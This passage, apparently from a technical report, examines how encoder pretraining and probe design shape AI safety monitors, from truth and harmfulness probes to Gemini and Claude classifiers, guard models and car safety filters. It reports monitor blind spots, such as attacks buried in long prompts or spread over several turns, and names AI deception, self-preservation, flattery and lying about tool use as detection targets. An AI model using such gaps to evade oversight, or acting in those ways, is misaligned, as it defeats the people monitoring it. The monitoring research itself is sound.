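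Tests on the language model Llama-3-8B give better support. Placing two false sentences before a question, instead of true ones, lowered the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55. A linear classifier on activations from the middle and later layers separated true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy. Pushing the activations in the "true" direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the model appears to use this direction.

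"True" here means consistent with most of the training text. A monitor that relies on the direction would probably accept a popular misconception and could flag a correct statement that contradicts it. Training the probe on more labelled examples would help only if the activations also record why the popular belief is wrong. A probe trained on ordinary text may also learn to detect formality instead of truth, because encyclopaedias are both more formal and more accurate than social media posts. Ravfogel and colleagues used artificial data to rule out that shortcut.

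### Masked tokens or next tokens?

Builders who prefer a separate text encoder can choose one trained to predict masked tokens, such as BERT. It uses the text on both sides of each token, while a next-token model uses only the text up to that point. In the request "Explain how this malware spreads so that I can remove it", a next-token model's activations at the word "malware" cannot reflect the harmless purpose that follows. A probe that scores every token and takes the highest score might flag the request because of its first half.

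*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compares the two objectives on the same architecture and data. The table gives the scores of the paper's 1-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning for each task. The masked model was pretrained with 40% of the tokens hidden.

| Task | Masked tokens | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | 92.9 | 92.5 |
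| Whether one sentence follows from another | 84.4 | 71.9 |
| Finding names in a text | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Finding relevant documents | 80.0 | 78.7 |

The choice of objective hardly mattered for sentiment and names, which a reader can often recognise from a few words. It mattered most when the model had to relate two pieces of text. A monitor that checks whether an assistant's answer contradicts a source document would depend on that ability.

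The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, though. Every model used bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, which was new to the next-token models, so some of the gap may come from that change. A further experiment with 610-million-parameter models suggests that the next-token models had not permanently lost the information. When a next-token model and a masked model each received 22,000 more steps of masked training, the next-token model did as well at question answering and document retrieval, and better at sentence classification. The scores also don't show what a probe could read from frozen activations, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned all their models.

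An earlier study did probe frozen features, and found much smaller differences. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT models with five objectives. One was the usual prediction of masked words. Another, deliberately strange, was to add up the character codes of a hidden word and give the remainder after division by 5. In a third, the "correct" answer for each hidden word was a random number. They then trained small neural networks on each layer to recognise grammatical properties, and reported the result from the best layer.

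| Property | Masked words | Character codes | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 88.5 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 86.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Main parts of the sentence | 76.9 | 81.4 | 71.4 |

The character-code objective may reward much the same knowledge of language as predicting the hidden word itself. The word determines the remainder, so a network that can guess the word from its context can also guess the remainder.

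Even the random objective sometimes did about as well as masked-word prediction. In a smaller model with eight layers, its features gave 86.1% accuracy on tense, compared with 85.9% for masked words. Alajrami and Aletras suspect that training data and model size matter more than the objective. However, they trained each probe on 100,000 labelled sentences. Someone building a monitor with a few hundred examples would need features that make the cue easier to learn, so the objective might matter more.

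### Sentence embeddings and the word "not"

Developers often train sentence embeddings with a contrastive loss like SimCLR's, using two texts of similar meaning in place of two altered copies of an image. The other texts in a batch are usually about different topics, so an encoder can match the pairs by topic alone. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" share a topic and nearly all their words. Unless the training data include such pairs as examples of different meanings, training does little to separate their embeddings.

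*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) illustrates the result with a headline about a polar bear study that may help fight obesity. Human judges rated the similarity of a paraphrase to the headline at 0.96, so an embedding should place the headline much closer to the paraphrase than to the headline's negation. Most of the general-purpose embeddings in the comparison did not do this.

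An embedding may still contain information about negation even when similarity scores barely reflect it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text encoders from vision-language models by subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The difference was 31% as long as an embedding and pointed in similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. Two embeddings of length 1 that differ by this much still have a cosine of about 0.95. A filter that blocks anything with a similarity above 0.9 would treat the two phrases alike, but a linear probe could respond to the shared direction. In these encoders, the filter's failure to distinguish the phrases therefore comes at least partly from the similarity score. However, when the difference vectors alone were used to rank images without a concept above images with it, the AUROC was only 0.70. The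 signal was also stronger for "not a" than for "no". To check whether a particular filter's embeddings contain this signal, a builder could train a probe on messages and their negations, then test it on topics left out of the training.

The objective may contribute more to a missed cue when the cue is tone. If the training pairs express the same meaning in different tones, such as a polite request and a threatening one, the loss directly penalises an embedding that records the tone. This prediction applies the content–style argument of von Kügelgen and colleagues to text, and a builder should test it.

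If a locksmith and a burglar type the same question about opening a lock, no text encoder can tell them apart, so a monitor would need other information, such as earlier messages.

### Instruction training as a second objective

Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. This instruction training rewards the model for recognising requests it should refuse, so the training can change how the model's activations represent harm.

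Researchers computed a harmfulness direction at each of 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. The direction is the mean activation for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless ones. It changed markedly when instruction training began. Directions from the first 10,000 steps of pretraining separated the two kinds of prompt well at checkpoints before instruction training, but much less well at later ones. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked both before and after instruction training began.

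The researchers also added directions to the finished model's activations to test whether the model used them. Directions from late pretraining modestly changed how often it refused, while those from after instruction training changed this much more. Pretraining had already produced a usable signal, and instruction training strengthened its link to behaviour. An old probe may therefore no longer work after a company updates its assistant.

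The scores of such probes can also be misleading. The AUROC was about 0.9 even near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and used different words. Even a network with nearly random weights can detect that difference. When the researchers reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It was high again after instruction training. The inflated early scores came from the data used to train and test the probe, so changing the pretraining objective would not have corrected them.

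Directions for seven categories of harm also remained distinct throughout training, and the direction for privacy violations was the furthest from the rest. A probe trained mostly on violent requests could therefore miss requests to expose someone's personal data.

### Reusing the assistant's computation

The most practical evidence comes from companies that use such monitors. In their 2025 study of requests about biological weapons, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with a classifier made by retraining only the last layer of the guarded model. The retrained layer added one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that adds about 25% more computation. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement, so the model's existing features already contained most of what this task needed.

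The retrained classifiers also did better on unfamiliar prompts than their validation errors would suggest. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the larger underlying model. They had not yet tested any of the classifiers against people trying to defeat those classifiers specifically.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) put the idea into production at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their linear probe reads the activations of every layer while the assistant writes. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

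On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information, the probe performed nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. This may be because some distinctions can be read only from several layers together, as Shai and colleagues' exclusive-or experiment suggests. But reading more layers also gives the probe more weights, which could improve its performance by itself.

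The probe needed an unusual training method because its labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one later turns dangerous. An ordinary loss would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. The probe did worse without either change, even though it read the same activations.

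In the deployed design, the probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. During a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The probe's errors overlapped less with the larger classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other, so averaging the probe's and the larger classifier's scores helped. Used alone, however, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifier did.

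### A probe that missed 88% of long attacks

Google DeepMind also uses probes to protect its Gemini models, and its results include an unusually clear case of a failure that could be mistaken for missing information. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then placed attack requests beside or between large amounts of ordinary code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table gives error rates in percent.

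| Probe | Training prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | Short | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention | Short | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Attention | Short and long | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Attention in short windows | Short | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and can give suspicious ones more weight. In a hypothetical example, 100 dangerous tokens each have a weight of 148 and every other token has a weight of 1. The dangerous tokens receive 94% of the total weight in a prompt with 900 other tokens, but less than 2% in a prompt with 900,000. Training a probe only on short prompts doesn't require weights large enough to prevent this.

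Training the same kind of probe on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%. The frozen model was the same, so its pretraining objective had not caused the misses. Because training on long prompts took 22 times the resources, Kramár and colleagues also tried changing the probe. They computed the weighted average within windows of ten tokens and took the highest result. This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks without being trained on any long prompts.

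Other errors are harder to explain. The windowed probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% when asked to classify the same conversations. The middle layer might lack something the whole model can work out, but part of the difference may come from Gemini having a lower threshold for flagging attacks, since it raised false alarms on 19.67% of similar harmless conversations, compared with 11.48% for the probe. Training on more varied conversations and probing additional layers would help separate these explanations.

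### Reading the situation or the coming action

The monitors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind look for dangerous content in a conversation. A monitor for an AI agent may have the harder job of detecting that the model is about to do something harmful. Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods for this in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (2026) and got negative results with all of them.

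One test used a direction that separated the activations of a fine-tuned coding model from those of its original version with an AUROC of 1.000. The researchers then examined 342 cases in which they had started an unsafe answer and the model continued it, and the direction's score never crossed the alarm threshold. The direction failed because it was built from examples that contrast two models, and separating those examples perfectly does not show whether either model is about to act harmfully.

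In a second test, probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified a prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but the best probe for the model's future behaviour reached only 0.801. That probe was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome. In five of the six combinations of subject areas, probes trained on one area brought no benefit in the other. If unsafe answers are more common in some areas than in others, a probe can score fairly well by recognising the area, much as a fog probe can learn to recognise image compression. More varied training data might remove this shortcut, but Fomin and colleagues' results do not show whether a better signal would remain.

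The third test included two scenarios with the same beginning. Gemma-3-27B's activations were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed. No probe could have predicted the different outcomes earlier, because a next-token model computes the same activations from the same preceding text.

Assistants usually sample each token at random from the predicted probabilities, which sets a similar limit. If a model takes a harmful action in 30% of runs from the same starting point, a probe on its activations at that point can at best predict the 30% risk, not which runs will be harmful. A different pretraining objective or more training data for the probe would not change that.

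A monitor can do better by reading further into the run. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) applied a probe at every token of a model's written reasoning and tracked how the score rose, fell or settled. These trajectories separated future behaviours better than a single score did. A monitor can also look for smaller signs of trouble than the harmful act itself. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes for 18 such indicators across several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and self-preservation.

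Recognising the situation can also be useful by itself. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B were about as good as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters at recognising conversations with serious potential consequences, on kinds of data the probes had not seen in training. Such a probe does not predict what the assistant will do, but an operator can use it to choose which conversations get a slower check that uses more compute.

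## Choosing, testing and combining encoders for a monitor

Someone who builds a monitor rarely controls how an encoder is pretrained, but can choose among finished encoders, layers, readouts and labels. For the car monitor that has to detect fog and unfamiliar obstacles, the builder might compare a caption-trained encoder such as CLIP with one trained to match altered views of an image, such as DINOv2.

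### Listing cues and nuisances

The builder first lists the properties that should change the monitor's decision and those that should not. For each property, the builder checks whether each encoder's pretraining objective rewards recording it, penalises recording it or does neither.

| Property | Role | Caption matching | View matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | Cue | Probably rewards | Partly penalises, through recolouring and blurring |
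| Light haze | Cue | Mostly ignores | Partly penalises, for the same reason |
| Mattress on the road | Cue | Rewards if captions mention it | Unclear, because crops may cut it out |
| Low sun | Nuisance | Sometimes rewards | Partly penalises |
| Image compression | Nuisance | Ignores | Partly penalises |

These predictions can be wrong. DINO's augmentations should have weakened its response to fog, yet it detected heavy fog well. Whisper kept information about background sounds that do not appear in its transcripts. The list is still useful for deciding what to test first and for finding encoders that probably have different weaknesses.

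### Building matched pairs

For each cue, the builder needs pairs of frames that differ only in that cue. Adding artificial fog to clear frames produces many such pairs, but the fog may look unrealistic. Photographs of one place on clear and foggy days contain real fog, but the traffic and light also change. Using both kinds helps because a monitor that separates only the artificial pairs has probably learned to detect the rendering.

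The builder can photograph a closed road with and without the mattress. Pasting a mattress into existing photographs is easier but leaves edges that a probe could detect. Pasting a piece of ordinary road into the frame without the mattress puts similar edges in both frames. Both frames also need the same compression.

The pairs should include difficult cases. Mootz and colleagues simulated many combinations of ball position, speed and action in their maze. They kept the 1,794 in which moving the block changed the action from safe to hazardous, then drew 600 of these at random. In most other scenes, the correct decision would have been the same wherever the block stood. A fog test similarly needs frames in which visibility is barely too poor for the car to continue.

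Before any training, the builder can quickly check an encoder by dividing the median distance between the two embeddings of a pair by the median distance between embeddings from different pairs. In the maze, this ratio was 0.000012 for the world model's encoder and 0.88 for the separate safety encoder. A tiny ratio is a warning, but a probe can sometimes detect a small shift if the shift always points in the same direction.

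### How many pairs are enough?

If a monitor misses a share p of hazards, the chance that it catches every hazard in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A monitor that catches all 300 hazards therefore has a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single miss raises that limit to about 1.6%. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the builder needs about 3,000 pairs without a miss.

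The calculation fails if the pairs are not independent. Thirty frames from each of ten foggy mornings also make 300 pairs, but all the frames from one morning may succeed or fail together. In the worst case the sample is effectively ten mornings, and the limit is 26%.

The result also applies only to hazards like those tested. Success with thick fog on motorways is no evidence about light haze in a city, so each cue needs its own pairs. In the maze, a filter that met its overall target still did much worse on the hazards that the block caused.

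### Choosing a remedy from the results

The builder can now test several readouts on several layers of each encoder. The distance score needs only clear frames. The linear probe and a small neural network need labelled pairs, and the test pairs have to come from different roads from the training pairs. A monitor separates a pair if it raises the alarm for the hazardous frame and not for the clear one. If every threshold flags 1% of clear frames, a monitor that ignores its input will separate about 1% of pairs.

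The table gives invented results for one encoder, as the percentage of pairs separated.

| Cue | Distance score, last layer | Linear probe, last layer | Neural network, last layer | Linear probe, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | 95 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Light haze | 20 | 45 | 60 | 94 |
| Mattress | 30 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| Thin cable across the road | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Black ice | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

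Any of these readouts would work for thick fog, but the earlier layer is the better choice for light haze. For the mattress, the better choice is a probe trained on labelled examples, because the distance score has difficulty detecting it, probably because irrelevant variation masks it.

For the cable and the ice, the builder has to find out whether the camera frame contains the cue at all. The builder can check by having people look at the frames and by training a small network directly on the pixels. If both detect the cable, another encoder may help. However, many image encoders shrink their input to a few hundred pixels across, which can erase a cable, so larger images or crops are worth trying first. If neither people nor any network can detect the ice, the car probably needs another sensor, such as a road-temperature gauge.

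### Changing the nuisances

The next tests keep the cue fixed and change the sun, the road surface, the camera or the compression. If low sun raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%, the average over a test set of sunny and cloudy frames will hide much of the increase. The builder should report each condition separately and add clear frames from any condition that causes many false alarms.

An easier test needs no examples of hazards. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted a density model to each encoder's embeddings of normal images, then blurred the images and added noise. The average log-likelihood fell by 81 for DINOv2, 282 for CLIP and 4,171 for a ResNet-50. This ranking correctly predicted which encoders would be better at detecting corrupted images.

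A correct ranking of only three encoders is modest evidence, though. The corrupted test images also included blur and noise, which made the prediction easier. Bhuyan warns that the test may not work for weather and recommends testing with the changes a builder expects, which for the car means adding fog.

### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate per frame can be misleading because a driver experiences separate alarms rather than individual frames. Suppose the car may raise at most one false alarm per ten hours of driving. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, about 30 hours of normal driving without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit.

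*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) describes a probe that had an excellent AUROC but still gave frequent warnings. Hiding part of the camera image from OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished the moments just before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on unobstructed runs, the probe averaged 3.32 separate warnings per unobstructed episode, although warnings were active only 2.63% of the time.

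Some of those warnings may have been correct, since the robot also failed in 43 of 100 unobstructed episodes. The AUROC is probably optimistic, because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of hiding part of it, the same probe reached only 0.689. They recommend testing on separate starting positions, tasks and kinds of visual change.

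### Combining two monitors

If no single encoder detects both fog and obstacles, the builder can use two monitors with different encoders and raise the alarm when either detects a hazard. Suppose the monitors miss 30% and 40% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 · 0.4 = 12% of hazards. If the weaker monitor also misses every hazard that the better one misses, both miss 30%, and adding the weaker monitor catches no more hazards than using the better one alone.

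The combined false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two monitors' rates. If each monitor flags 1% of clear frames, together they flag between 1% and 2%. Neither calculation replaces a measurement, so the builder should run both monitors on the same pairs and count the hazards that both miss.

Bhuyan's main experiment gave each of the three encoders its own detector and combined the scores. The method converts each score into the share of normal images (from CIFAR-10) that look at least as unusual, then uses the smallest of the three shares. The table gives the AUROC.

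| Encoder | Photographs of house numbers | New object classes | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| Combination | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

The combination is slightly worse than the best encoder in every column because adding detectors requires a stricter threshold for each one. If three independent detectors can flag at most 5% of normal images between them, each can flag only about 1.7%. But the combination has no serious weakness on these tests. Leaving out the ResNet-50 lowered the combination's AUROC for corrupted images from 0.961 to 0.834.

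DINOv2's weakness is partly due to the density model. With a nearest-neighbour rule, the same features reached 0.867 on corrupted images, though at the usual threshold this rule still accepted 75% of them as normal. Combining encoders can also make detection worse. With CIFAR-100 as the normal images, the combination reached 0.806 on house numbers, compared with 0.903 for CLIP alone. Bhuyan's results are a reason to test combinations of different encoders on the car, but they don't show which encoders to use there.

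### Guard models with OOD detectors

A guard model is a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models detect kinds of failure they were not trained on, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about using software tools. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a guard model with 9 billion parameters detected an average of 38.8% of the unfamiliar failures.

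They then added two OOD scores. Perplexity measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the new text. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the guard model's activations are from those for safe conversations. Together, the scores raised the detection rate to 45.7%. They chose the weight of these scores without using any unfamiliar failures, so the test was fair in that respect.

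Combining five guard models did not help, and the detection rate was 37.1%. Their outputs were highly correlated, as when one monitor's misses fall within another's. The OOD scores helped because they instead measure whether a conversation resembles the training data.

The results behind this average vary widely. The detection rate rose from 46.3% to 70.0% for jailbreaks but only from 0.0% to 0.6% for insecure code, and it stayed below 3% for both kinds of lie about tools. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a few suspicious ones hardly change it. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5%, no combination improved on the guard model by more than 2.3 percentage points.

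The OOD scores also flagged harmless conversations that looked unusual. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none, but the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the normal data reduced this false alarm rate to 7.6%, and the detection rate for the unfamiliar failures stayed at 44.8%. The correction was easy because the researchers knew the harmless conversations were in Swahili. A company would have to discover each such group from its false alarms.

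### Frozen or fine-tuned?

If none of the frozen encoders keeps a cue, the builder can fine-tune one on labelled hazards. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares frozen and fine-tuned encoders in robot safety filters. In one simulation, a car steers past two obstacles, and in another, it crosses an arena full of hazards to reach a goal. The table gives the average number of time steps the car spent in a failure state per episode, and the share of arena episodes in which it reached the goal. Each cell shows the result for the frozen encoder, then for the fine-tuned one.

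| Encoder | Steering: failures | Arena: failures | Arena: goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, summary vector | 4.96 / 0.60 | 48.62 / 30.68 | 44% / 26% |
| VC-1, a masked autoencoder | 8.92 / 7.26 | 53.48 / 19.40 | 38% / 24% |
| R3M, trained on video and text | 8.44 / 7.90 | 73.42 / 48.52 | 86% / 32% |
| ResNet-50, trained on labels | 8.76 / 5.50 | 54.82 / 19.74 | 42% / 20% |

Without a filter, the steering car averaged 8.18 failures, so three of these frozen encoders produced filters that were worse than none. Across the three simulations that Tabbara and colleagues ran with filters, fine-tuning increased failures in only two of 18 cases, but in the arena it usually made the car reach fewer goals. Without a filter, the car reached every goal there but had 61.06 failures per episode. A filter can reduce failures by stopping the car too often, so a builder has to measure both failures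 and goals reached.

Their results also show that good classification is not enough for a safety filter. In a third simulation, a humanoid robot must put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. With frozen DINOv2 features, a failure classifier that used all the patch vectors correlated better with the true failures than one that used the summary vector (0.770 against 0.451). Yet the filter that used the patch vectors allowed 3.52 failures per episode, while the one that used the summary vector allowed only 1.28. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the much larger set of numbers made it harder to learn which states lead to failure later. They tested each filter on only 50 episodes, so small differences may be due to chance.

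Comparisons of other kinds of monitor have mixed results, and many change both the encoder and the training. For fake speech, Hurt and colleagues compared a frozen XEUS encoder with a fine-tuned XLSR-53. The frozen XEUS had a lower equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 (16.7% against 27.8%) but a higher one on In-the-Wild (34.0% against 24.4%). When they compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of XLSR-53, the fine-tuned version did better on every test set, although the frozen version trained erratically.

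*Beyond Classification* (2026) has the same difficulty. A frozen pathology encoder detected dividing cells slightly better than a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images from a new source, while the ResNet-50 did better on familiar images. But the two networks also differ in size and pretraining.

With few labels, a probe on a frozen encoder can be a good choice. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a probe trained on about 25 examples per class scored 0.893 at detecting text from unfamiliar AI generators, while a detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples scored 0.831. But when both received the same data, fine-tuning was better on four of five architectures. For images, *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* reports that a frozen DINOv3 encoder reached an AUROC of 0.943, close to the results of fine-tuned models, on a difficult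 test with similar object classes.

Road obstacles are a counterexample. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists results on 60 photographs of unusual objects on roads, where the best method with special training had an FPR95 of 2.1% and the best without it had 9.8%. The car's builder therefore has good reason to test a fine-tuned encoder as well as the frozen ones.

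### What fine-tuning can erase

Fine-tuning an encoder on known hazards can remove information that would have revealed unknown ones. For example, fine-tuning on fog labels does not train the encoder to distinguish two clear frames when only one contains a mattress.

*FiberTune* (Lin, Huang et al., 2026) describes this problem for robots. It defines an action fibre as the set of internal representations that lead to the same action. Moving a representation within its fibre does not change the training loss, so fine-tuning on actions does nothing to preserve differences within a fibre. For example, the colour of a block may not affect how the robot should grip it.

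*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) tested OpenVLA for such losses. The robot had to put a carrot on whichever board showed a named sign, symbol or colour. Compared with the vision-language model it was built from, OpenVLA did much worse with traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols, but about as well with colours. The researchers suspect that OpenVLA still handled colours well because robots need them and the training data contain them. The vision-language model only had to answer questions about the boards, so some of the drop may come from the difficulty of acting on the answer, though that would not explain why colours were unaffected.

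FiberTune's remedy adds two terms to the training objective. One pulls the part of the representation that does not affect the action towards the features of a frozen image encoder, and the other keeps that part spread over many directions. On a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 72.7% to 78.1% over 128 trials per method. With a green block, a colour not in the training data, successes rose from 15 to 20 out of 32, but this is too few trials for a firm conclusion. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) also keeps a fine-tuned image encoder's features close to the originals, and reports less forgetting without lower accuracy on the new task.

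Fine-tuning does not always harm the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues got a detection rate of 44.8% using Mahalanobis distance in the fine-tuned guard model, and 39.4% using it in the original pretrained model. Learning to recognise unsafe conversations had apparently made other failures easier to detect too. In the earlier DINOv2 experiment, fine-tuning on class labels improved detection of new classes but weakened detection of new domains.

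A cautious builder can keep the frozen encoder for a broad OOD score and fine-tune a separate copy for the known hazards, much as the maze study used a separate safety encoder. The monitor then has to run two networks. Replacing the frozen encoder with the fine-tuned copy avoids this, but the builder then has to repeat every matched-pair test, including those for cues that the fine-tuning did not target.

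### Hazards nobody listed

Matched pairs can test only for cues that someone has thought of, and a detector trained only on known problems can do badly on new ones. In one test in *IMPACT* (2026), a time-series anomaly detector had an AUROC of 0.971 on the kinds of anomaly it was trained on and 0.607 on other kinds.

*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) found a similar weakness with data from a particle detector at CERN. A model trained on known defects detected 17.4% of unfamiliar defects, while a simple scan detected 24.5%. Adding generic simulated faults to the training raised the model's detection rate to about 34%. The simulated faults shared broad mechanisms with the test defects, so a defect with a completely new mechanism might be harder to detect. For the car, the builder could similarly train on random smears, dark patches and losses of contrast.

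A broad OOD score needs no list of hazards, but it detects a new hazard only if the hazard changes the embedding enough. The car can also measure contrast, sharpness and brightness in the raw frame, which would reveal a covered lens even if the encoder ignored the covering.

Such checks are unlikely to detect a mattress. Bhuyan lists several detectors that work on pixels instead of embeddings. With CIFAR-10 as the normal images, two of them reached AUROCs above 0.99 on house numbers, which look very different, but only 0.607 and 0.775 on CIFAR-100, whose objects look similar.

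Depth estimates can help a monitor detect obstacles. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) estimates depth from a single image and checks whether a suspicious region rises above the road. This helps distinguish an object such as a mattress from a shadow or a patch of new asphalt, which lies flat. The paper describes depth as independent of the scene's appearance, but the depth network uses the same camera image, so thick fog could cause errors in both the depth estimate and the appearance-based signal. Radar would be a more independent check because it doesn't use the camera.

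The car should also save the raw frames from before every crash and every unexpected takeover by the driver, because the embeddings may lack the cue that the builder needs to find.
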